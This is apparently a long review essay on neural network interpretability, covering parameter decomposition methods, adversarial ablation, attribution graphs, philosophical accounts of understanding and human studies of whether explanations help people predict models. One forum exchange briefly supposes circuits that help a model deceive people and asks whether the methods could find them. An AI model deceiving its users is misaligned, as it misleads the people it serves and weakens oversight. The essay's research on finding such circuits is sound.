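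Which set is the better explanation depends on what we want to explain. The six subcomponents partly explain why the model prefers "her" to "his". But they are badly misleading about why the probability is 58.6%, or about what the model would do with other parts missing.

"The prince lost" had its own set of six subcomponents, some of which respond to men more often than women but are active for both. With only these six, the model predicted "his" even after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates a woman. Researchers can test that hypothesis on other sentences, and it would have been very hard to find by reading the weights.

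Another case shows how a weak removal test can hide an important part. After "< u , v", the model correctly predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 54.7%. Removing the subcomponents through which layer 1 passes on information from earlier tokens lowers this to 1.5%. But when the researchers made the same removal with all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents switched off, the probability stayed close to 100%. From the second test alone, we would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need layer 1 for this prediction. In a forum post, the researchers say this casts doubt on many earlier attempts to identify the part of a network responsible for a task, because most of them used no adversarial search.

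The decomposition can also capture as one computation what the model's architecture splits across several heads. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend to the preceding token, and a head-by-head description would list this as several separate facts. VPD found one subcomponent in the layer's "query" matrix and one in its "key" matrix (the matrices that determine where the heads attend) that span heads and are important for over 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference.

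### How much removal should an explanation survive?

Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far adversarial ablation could move the model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the altered model typically gives almost no probability to the tokens that the original predicted, even though the search could fully remove only parts with an importance of 0. By the paper's own definition, the decomposition is therefore not completely faithful to the mechanism.

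Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, though. Circuits that have nothing to do with the current input may each push the output slightly up or down. These small pushes mostly cancel, but a search could remove all the circuits that push down, leaving only those that push up. We might still want to call these circuits unimportant, because their combined effect stays small unless someone deliberately removes the ones that push in the same direction.

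The researchers made the search use the same removals for 128 passages of text at once, so that it couldn't exploit such noise on a single input. The divergence still reached 40.2, which is hard to dismiss as noise in one passage. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible, but they don't know how much robustness an explanation needs. They suggest considering which removals someone would make in practice. For example, a person who removes a model's knowledge of biology wants it to keep working on other subjects, and is unlikely to choose the worst possible combination of removals by accident.

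### Changing an emoticon by hand

If we know what a subcomponent reads and writes, we should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the pattern that one of these subcomponents writes with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". Without any further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

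They compared this with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. They trained the LoRA versions to produce the same surprised faces while changing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

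The manual edit is better evidence than an intervention that a computer found by searching for one that worked, because the researchers used their description of the subcomponent to work out what to change. But the edit tests only half of that description, because they replaced what the subcomponent writes. The result confirms that the subcomponent reads the start of an emoticon, but gives little evidence of what it originally did with that information.

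Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to choose LoRA's training examples, which were all places where the chosen subcomponent mattered. Someone without the decomposition would have had to find these examples another way. They chose this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons, and they call it "cherry picked". They think manual edits could be useful when good training examples are hard to find.

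### What the parts leave out

The chains in the princess example come from an attribution graph, a diagram in which the number on each arrow measures how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input. The researchers calculate this number by multiplying how active the earlier subcomponent was by its importance and by how sensitive the later subcomponent is to small changes in the earlier one.

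An attribution graph can't compute the model's output. On the input −3, a graph of the two-neuron network would attribute 3 to the second neuron and 0 to the first. We couldn't tell from those numbers that the first neuron would produce the output instead on the input 5. We need the computational graph to predict that, because it includes the rule that turns each neuron's inputs into its output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations of the language model are incomplete for this reason.

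The numbers can also be misleading on the input they describe. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change upstream barely affects it, so the graph shows a weak influence. But removing the upstream part altogether might redirect the head's attention completely.

A related problem is that VPD looks for short descriptions of the weights in use, a goal connected to minimum description length, while we want a short description of the computation. Two subcomponents may each be easy to describe and still interact in a complicated way when they feed the same neuron. Early results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider these results far from definitive.

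Even a rank-one subcomponent may not compute something simple. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the pattern they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. To discourage this, VPD applies a larger penalty to one subcomponent that matters half the time than to two that each matter a quarter of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

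Their forum post describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One reader worried that VPD depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, because the circuits we most want to understand, such as ones that help a model deceive people, might be active most of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the two subcomponents for attending to the preceding token, which are active almost everywhere. But the researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

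### Do mechanisms add up?

All three methods assume weight linearity, which means that a network's mechanisms combine by addition. If one set of weights carries out mechanism A and another carries out mechanism B, then a network with both mechanisms should have the sum of the two sets as its weights. This assumption is much stronger than the fact that the parts sum to the network's weights, which the remainder guarantees whether or not the real mechanisms add.

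Superposition gives us a reason to doubt that parts that sum exactly to the weights explain a model. Imagine a layer with two neurons that stores three patterns as directions 120 degrees apart, followed by a matrix that passes everything on unchanged. We might describe this matrix with three rank-one parts, each of which reads one pattern and writes it back. These parts add up to 1.5 times the matrix because the directions aren't perpendicular. We could conclude that the real mechanisms don't add up to the weights, or that the matrix has only one mechanism, which copies whatever it receives.

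A similar disagreement arose in a forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). One reader expected the parts of a network in superposition to sum to more than its weights, because the same weights serve several computations at once. A co-author replied that in the existing theory of circuits in superposition, the weights of the circuits "literally do sum" to those of the network. Although a layer can hold more patterns than it has neurons, a network can't have more circuits than weights. If a matrix applies the same transformation to everything, the co-author wants SPD to report one transformation rather than one for each pattern.

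The reader was not persuaded, because SPD had left the output matrix of one toy network as a single block, and the reader thought that matrix was the only part worth explaining. The author expected real networks to use output matrices in much the same way, since reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Olah and colleagues also questioned in a 2025 report whether mechanisms combine linearly in the weights. Nobody has settled this for language models. The high divergence after 320 steps might mean that some mechanisms don't add, but it could also come from harmless noise or imperfect training.

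It would help to test the methods on a network in superposition whose mechanisms we already know. APD's developers built the disputed toy network partly for this purpose, intending it to compute more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the network probably doesn't work as intended, and the author in the forum discussion agreed that it was a worse test than they had hoped. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a different training objective produced superposition. The researchers worked out how the new network operates and plan to check parameter decomposition against their answer.

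*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a related method, ASPD, that decomposes all 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Earlier research had identified which attention heads this model uses to determine who receives an object in a sentence, so the components could be compared with those findings. ASPD recovered parts of the known mechanism, including two components in one head that respond to names and to the tokens that follow names. Removing them suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. ASPD did not separate every mechanism as finely as possible, and agreement with an earlier account is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because the earlier account could be incomplete.

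## Must a human be able to follow the explanation?

An explanation that no human can follow can still be correct and usable by a computer, but it won't help anyone understand the network. Even if each of the 442,368 components of GPT-2 small had a clear meaning, no one could keep them all in mind. Whether that makes the explanation a failure depends on what we mean by following it and what we wanted it for.

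### Carrying out the steps

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard account of simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton takes this to suggest that the person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

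We can measure how hard a model is to follow by its total size or by the work that one prediction takes, and the two can differ greatly. The decision tree for the forest network has more than seven million nodes, but a single decision takes at most 96 tests. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are so limited that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. So no model is simulatable just because of its type. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

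ARC's network with 432 weights does fairly well if we judge it by how long one prediction takes to work out by hand. For a list of ten numbers, a person would need to do 2,624 multiplications and some additions. At ten seconds each, the multiplications take a little over seven hours. The person would then know which position the network picks for that list, but not why the network is usually right. ARC's researchers couldn't fully explain that either, although they can run the network as often as they like.

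In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers may be perfect, but the person doesn't know what they mean. Searle was arguing about whether computers can understand language, but the example also shows that someone can carry out every step of a procedure without understanding what it achieves.

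### Seeing roughly what will happen

Understanding seems to require a different ability, that of seeing roughly what will happen without carrying out the steps. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) built a theory of understanding around this ability. They call a scientific theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without exact calculations.

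According to the kinetic theory of gases, for example, heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Anyone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can work this out without any numbers. Someone who only puts the temperature into a formula gets the exact pressure but may not know why it rose.

*Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) raises a possible objection to this example, that somebody must have done the exact calculations at some point, or must at least know how the energy of the molecules depends on the temperature. That is true, but the criterion concerns what people can do once they have the theory, not how they arrived at it. We needed algebra to find out that the ten-weight network subtracts one input from the other. Now that we know, we can see at once that raising only the first number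 will lower the first output.

Intelligibility isn't enough for understanding, though. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the theory, in which we understand a phenomenon if we have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. "P alone stores the first number" is easy to reason with, but it gives wrong predictions about the ten-weight network, so it provides no understanding. "The network picks the smaller number" gives correct predictions without any calculation, but it is as empty as the dormitive virtue if we want to explain that choice. The intelligibility criterion therefore adds a requirement to a theory of explanation and can't replace one.

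The definition also allows a reformulation to make a theory intelligible, because a theory counts as intelligible if scientists can see its consequences in at least one of its representations. The ten weights and the subtraction represent the same function, but most people can foresee what the network will do only from the subtraction. A practiced reader might see the subtraction in the weights immediately. De Regt and colleagues accept this, because they hold that intelligibility depends on people's skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory. They also regard the test as sufficient but not necessary, and as suited mainly to theories that use numbers.

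Astrophysicists have much the same problem with their own simulations. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. A bubble of gas forms around the remains, and its surface is at the right temperature to produce the visible and ultraviolet light that astronomers have observed from such events. The researchers wrote the program and know all its equations, but it may still not be obvious which assumptions produced which result. Some astrophysicists find out by picturing how the system evolves, while others prefer a mathematical derivation. Either way, they need to see how the assumptions lead to the result, and watching the program run may not show them.

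Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply the same standard to AI. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every chemical reaction. Scientists would be delighted, but they would still want to know how it made its predictions. Even if an AI system found the best possible material for batteries, this wouldn't count as understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principles to other problems without a computer. By this standard, a neural network is still an oracle after we write out its forward pass, because the arithmetic doesn't help us anticipate its next prediction.

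### A transformer with no algorithmic mystery

The clearest case of one ability without the other is a simplified language model that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model has a single layer of attention heads and none of the hidden neurons that most transformers also contain. They analysed it with path expansion, which Gross and colleagues later applied to networks that find the largest number. The result is a sum with one term for each route from the input to the prediction.

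One route goes directly from the current token to the prediction. Its table lists how each token changes the score of every possible next token. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely. Each attention head adds two more tables:

- The attention table lists how strongly each current token attends to each possible earlier token.
- The output table lists how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token.

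A head's two tables together describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". When the model reaches "in", the head attends back to "keep", which raises the score of "mind".

This is an exact rewriting of the simplified model, and it is much more informative than reordering the neurons because every entry in the tables concerns particular pieces of text, while a weight in the original model connects internal values with no obvious meaning. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

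Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. These heads make a token from earlier in the text more likely to appear again where it would fit. Some of them can complete names that the model splits into several tokens. "Ralph" is usually a single token when it follows a space, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". When such a head reaches "R", it attends to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph".

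The tables also explain some strange mistakes. Suppose "in" and "at" each give half of a head's attention to an earlier "keep", and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". After "keep … in", the head correctly adds 2 to the score of "mind", but it also adds 2 to the score of "bay", because the output table can't take "in" into account. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Someone who understands this can predict errors of this kind without running the model.

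The tables are too large for a person to read in full. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. With 12 heads, there are 25 tables and more than 60 billion entries, which would take about 2,000 years to read at one per second. A single calculation is much more manageable. Leaving aside the effects of position, finding the score of one possible next token after a ten-token text takes only 241 entries, one for the direct route and 20 for each head.

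Elhage and colleagues asked whether they now "fully understood" such models. They concluded that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", and compared their understanding to looking at a large database and knowing what it means to query it. But they found "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They described the original model as a compressed Chinese room, which the expansion had turned into "a giant pile of cards".

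So the expansion shows how the model computes its predictions, but it makes only some of the model's behaviour intelligible in de Regt's sense. For most texts, we would have to look up the entries and add them together to know what the model will predict.

We can also draw the wrong conclusion from an individual entry if we look at it alone, even when we know exactly what it means. A head may have an entry of zero for a useful pattern only because another head already handles it. Lipton gives a similar warning about simple statistical models of flu risk, in which the weight on one factor may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

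Elhage and colleagues also tried to summarise the tables. To detect copying, they looked for mixtures of tokens that raise their own scores when a head attends to them, which show up as positive eigenvalues of the output table. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads do a significant amount of copying. But a table whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. A person can remember and reason with the summary "most heads copy", but it lacks the exactness of the tables, which are impossible to remember.

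*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents intelligibility as complementary to Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression. A good graph, for instance, can compress a lot of data and also show us the pattern in it. In the one-layer transformer, the two ideas conflict at first, because the weights are a far shorter exact description than the tables, but the tables made the copying and the mistakes visible. Of the three descriptions, only the summary is both short and intelligible.

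A short summary of everything a model has learned may not exist. For example, one pattern in the tables makes "nes" more likely after "Israel … K", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. No general rule about language would let us work that out. If a model has learned a huge number of separate facts like this one, even a well-written complete account of it has to be long.

### Is everything important within human reach?

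Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand how networks work. They call the claim that humans can do this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, as long as the system belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that humans can understand most of it.

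The main threat Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider is that networks may use concepts that people don't have. This needn't be a problem if people can learn them. Neuron 6 of the 432-weight network, for example, holds roughly "the largest number so far, ignoring the one just before the latest, minus the latest". Few people have a ready-made concept for this, but one sentence is enough to explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that a network relies on and that no explanation could convey to a human. If networks depend heavily on alien concepts, interpretability may be impossible.

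The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory, and perhaps any sufficiently capable intelligence can likewise understand any other in the same class.

But the analogy is weakest on understanding, where the principle most depends on it. A person with enough time and paper can already carry out any computation step by step, as we did with the 432-weight network in seven hours. Being able to do this doesn't guarantee that we can see what the computation will do without going through the steps. Supporting the principle would require a similar result about understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi haven't yet defined the classes that result would cover. They say they offer no argument for the principle,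 and they invite others to make it precise and to prove or refute it.

The one-layer transformer shows that size can be an obstacle even when there are no alien concepts. Every entry in its tables concerns ordinary pieces of text, and a person with a good search tool could look up any of them. If being able to look up entries counts as understanding the model, the strong principle holds for it, but the principle then guarantees much less than it seems to. If it doesn't count, the principle could fail simply because there is too much for a person to take in.

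People have understood surprising results found by computers in some encouraging cases. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for the crystal structure of ammonia at high pressure. The researchers expected a dense arrangement of NH₃ molecules, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation. But this explanation relied on an existing concept, so the case is little evidence of whether people could grasp entirely new ones.

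Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the principle is true, people could use interpretability to learn whatever machines discover about the world. If even the weak version is false, they think researchers who study networks for the sake of AI safety should consider working on something else.

### Explanations for a computer to use

Hempel thought the quality of an explanation had little to do with whether it satisfied its audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaegwon Kim later objected that we want explanations because we want to understand things, so a theory of explanation must account for understanding.

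ARC's approach is closer to Hempel's. For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its performance mechanistically, and no person has to find the estimate illuminating. ARC wants algorithms that produce such estimates for networks far too large for anyone to study neuron by neuron. It regards its detailed study of the 432-weight network as mainly a warm-up. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

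The explanations ARC has in mind could be about as long as the network's weights. A large language model has billions of weights, so a person could not read an explanation of that length.

For some purposes, a human wouldn't need to follow the explanation. For example, to estimate the risk of a disastrous behavior that occurs only once in a billion runs, we need a reliable number, and that number is just as useful if nobody understands how the model works. ARC says it is more focused on applications like this than on understanding for its own sake.

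We would still need some reason to trust the number. A person can get that reason by understanding the method, without understanding the network. For example, someone who follows the general argument behind Gross and colleagues' proofs can trust the guaranteed accuracy without looking at the weights.

ARC disagrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi less than it seems to. They hold that the best explanation depends on what the reader wants to do with it, and by that standard ARC's explanations could be very good ones for a computer that has to produce an estimate. But if networks turned out to be full of alien concepts, ARC's approach could still work, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi's project might not.

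I would not call a network understood on the strength of ARC's estimates alone.

### AI systems as readers

An AI system could also read an explanation that is too long for people and give them a shorter one. Krenn and colleagues write that a computer can contribute to scientific understanding as a microscope that provides new data or as a muse that suggests ideas. In both cases, people do the understanding. A computer could also be an "agent of understanding" itself, though they had found no examples of this as of 2022.

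*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) describes two conditions that Krenn and colleagues propose for an artificial agent. The agent must be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, and it must be able to transfer its understanding to a human expert. The paper adds that it is unclear whether an AI system has to understand something itself to help people understand it.

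Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on understanding just by telling others things. If someone tells us that the next train leaves at 4:15, we know when it leaves. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding doesn't pass between people in this way, and Alison Hills argues that this is because understanding is an ability, which people usually have to develop for themselves. Others point to easy cases. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", we immediately understand why. But we already know how traffic delays people, and the explanation would mean little to someone who had never heard of cars.

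The same is true of summaries by AI systems. Suppose a system reads all 60 billion entries of the one-layer transformer and reports that the model is safe to use. If the system is reliable, we may know that the model is safe, but we don't understand why. If it instead reports that most of the heads copy earlier tokens, a reader who knows what an attention head does can use this to predict what the model will do with a new text.

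We can't check a summary of the tables against every entry, and it may leave out something important. "The model completes common phrases" is a fair description of the head that promotes "keep in mind", but nobody could predict from it that the head also promotes "keep in bay". We can test a summary without reading the tables by using it to predict what the model will do, especially in unusual cases or after removing part of the model. These tests can still miss errors that we don't think to look for.

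Mathematicians faced a similar situation in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI system Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts certified the proof as correct the next day and looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports on a later version with only 76,000 lines. Its "readable" edition is about four times as long. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is still incomplete. Certifying by computer that the hypothesis is true is a separate task from helping people understand why.

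Readers can be wrong about whether a summary has helped them, so we can't rely on asking them. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter stays in the air when they don't. Explanations of AI models can create the same illusion. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes experiments in which users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them work out what the model would do.

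## Does the description help people predict the network?

We can test how well people predict a network's behaviour, rather than asking them whether a description helped. Predictive uplift is their accuracy with the description minus their accuracy without it. If people correctly predict 70% of the network's answers without the description and 85% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Predictive uplift differs from simulatability in Lipton's strict sense, which concerns whether a person can work through the network's calculations at all.

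We have to subtract because people can often predict a network without any description of it. Anyone who sees the ten-weight network choose the 3 from (3, 5) and the 2 from (9, 2) will probably guess that it picks the smaller number. A network can also become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the description. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to train language models so that their behaviour matches their own stated rules. After one version of this training, the accuracy of an AI predictor that never saw the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, so we shouldn't credit the rules with that improvement.

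### How to run a fair test

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the model's output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps people predict the effects of such changes.

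For either task, a sound experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose test inputs that people haven't seen and that the description doesn't mention. Where possible, the network should be wrong on about half of them, because otherwise people can score well just by giving the correct answer.
2. Divide people into two groups at random. Show both groups the same examples of inputs with the network's outputs, and give only one group the description.
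3. Give both groups the same total time. If the group with the description studied for longer, the extra time could account for its better score.
4. Take the description away before the test, or make sure that nobody can read the answers off it.
5. Have everyone answer every question, so that people can't improve their score by skipping the hard ones. Then subtract one group's accuracy from the other's.

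*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) shows why the fourth step matters with a hypothetical explanation that encodes only the network's answer. People who saw it during the test could score 100% without learning anything about how the network works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that written explanations can give the answer away this way, and uses only explanations that point to parts of the input.

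Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people see ten pairs of numbers and the position that the ten-weight network picked for each. Half of them also get the list of the network's four linear regions, which shows which neuron is active at each step. The results might be:

| Question (all figures invented) | Examples only | Examples and list | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which position will the network pick for a new pair? | 96% | 97% | 1 point |
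| Will it still pick a position if we delete Q? | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

The list barely helps with new pairs, because ten examples are enough to reveal the pattern. It helps a lot with the deletion, where the other group can only guess. So a description's uplift depends on the questions and on who answers them.

Researchers also scale the result in different ways. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the uplift by the largest uplift possible, which gives 1/4 = 25% for new pairs and 30/50 = 60% for the deletion. This score is unstable when people already do well without the description: one more right answer in a hundred would double the 25% to 50%. Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with the description by accuracy without it, which gives 1.01 for new pairs and 1.6 for the deletion.

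### Showing people the weights

Colin and colleagues take it as obvious that a full list of a network's parameters would be completely faithful but far too complex to understand. None of the main studies of predictive uplift tests this directly by comparing people who have an exact rewriting of a network's weights with people who have only examples, though two older studies come close.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, turned the weights of very small neural networks into worksheets of multiplications and additions, and recruited 1,000 people to work through them. Of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried, 556 (60%) found the network's yes-or-no answer, where guessing would be right half the time. The 930 then predicted how the network would answer after a small change to the input. They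 could see their finished worksheet but had no space to redo it. On this task 499 (54%) were right, which is statistically no better than guessing.

Many of these people had just carried out the network's whole calculation but still couldn't tell what a small change would do. This is good evidence that following a network's steps and predicting roughly what it will do are different abilities. The same people did much better with decision trees, where 77% were right on each task. But Slack and colleagues trained those trees separately, so we can learn little from this result about trees converted from networks, which have mixed tests and extra branches. The study also had no group without the worksheet, so we can't calculate how much the worksheet improved predictions.

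The closest thing to a controlled test of an exact description used linear formulas instead of neural networks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, people saw a formula's price predictions for ten New York apartments, then guessed its predictions for new ones. The formula used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test. Only some people could see the number by which the formula multiplied each feature.

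With two features, people who could see these numbers guessed the formula's predictions better than the other groups did. With eight features, people who could see the numbers made larger errors than every other group, including people who saw no numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned the eight-feature comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new people showed the same pattern. If eight numbers are already too many, a list of 432 weights is unlikely to do better.

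The visible numbers also distracted people from the apartments. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula greatly overvalued it because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the formula's numbers followed this prediction more closely than people who couldn't. In the last experiment, a short note that the apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the difference.

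Simplified rewritings help people predict the network better, although they are no longer exact. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six measurements, then fitted a short decision tree and a linear formula to each network. They gave 340 people the tree, the formula or a mixture of the two. On the mushroom network, people who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of its answers, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the formula.

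On the wine network, people did better with the formula because they remembered it better. When both descriptions were out of sight, people who had studied the formula were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who had studied the tree. When asked to reverse the network's answer by changing one measurement, the formula group succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and the tree group in 26.8%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had chosen test inputs on which each description agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who applied either one perfectly would have scored 90%. Readers' mistakes account for the gap between that and the actual scores. Everyone in the study had seen a description, so these figures compare the descriptions with each other and don't show how much either one helps beyond examples alone.

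### Explanations of single predictions

Most human studies test explanations of single predictions rather than rewritings of whole networks. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers.

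In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted its answers on the same inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the network would respond to an altered input, first without an explanation of its answer to the original input and then with one.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME's estimates of feature importance raised people's accuracy in predicting the income network by 11 points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Combining several methods raised accuracy on the income network by only 0.3 points. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

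One of the failures shows how an explanation can be too narrow to help with prediction. The network gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and one method gave the presence of that word as the condition for the rating. Students were asked to predict the rating of an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words changed too. Even if the explanation was accurate, it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the altered one. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were right.

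Colin and colleagues object to testing the same people twice, always with explanations the second time, because practice alone could raise the later scores, so they assigned each of 1,150 participants to a single group. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. One group got heatmaps that had nothing to do with the network, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder.

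The benefit depended heavily on the network:

- One network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. The best heatmaps raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 82.5%, while the irrelevant ones lowered it slightly.
- Another network classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The best heatmaps raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 84.8%.
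- A third network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No heatmap method helped people predict its answers.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image affect a network's output but not which features of those parts matter. With the huskies, seeing the snow highlighted is enough to predict the output. With the foxes, a heatmap might highlight the ears of both animals, and a reader would still not know which feature of the ears mattered. Their finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation.

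They also compared each method's usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how much removing the highlighted pixels lowers the network's confidence. On the huskies and the leaves, some of the methods that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful to people. This measure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the methods on people.

### Feeling that one understands

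A study of language models that explain themselves gives the clearest evidence that explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When people also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

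The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. At other times, participants relied on a plausible detail that had no bearing on what GPT-4 would say next. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this explanation as persuasive but not diagnostic.

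In Hase and Bansal's study, too, students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations didn't clearly help them predict the model. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is consistent with a weak link between ratings and accuracy, so ratings may still be somewhat informative, but the study shows that they can't replace a prediction test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite other work in which people's own reports of their understanding often didn't correlate with their measured understanding.

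### Language models as readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to make the predictions in place of people, and compared the results with those of user studies. More recent work mostly uses language models instead of human readers.

Language models can respond to explanations differently from people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 31 points on average, that of a stronger one by about 15, and that of people by 2. On the questions people answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Evidence that an explanation helps a language model is therefore weak evidence that it helps people.

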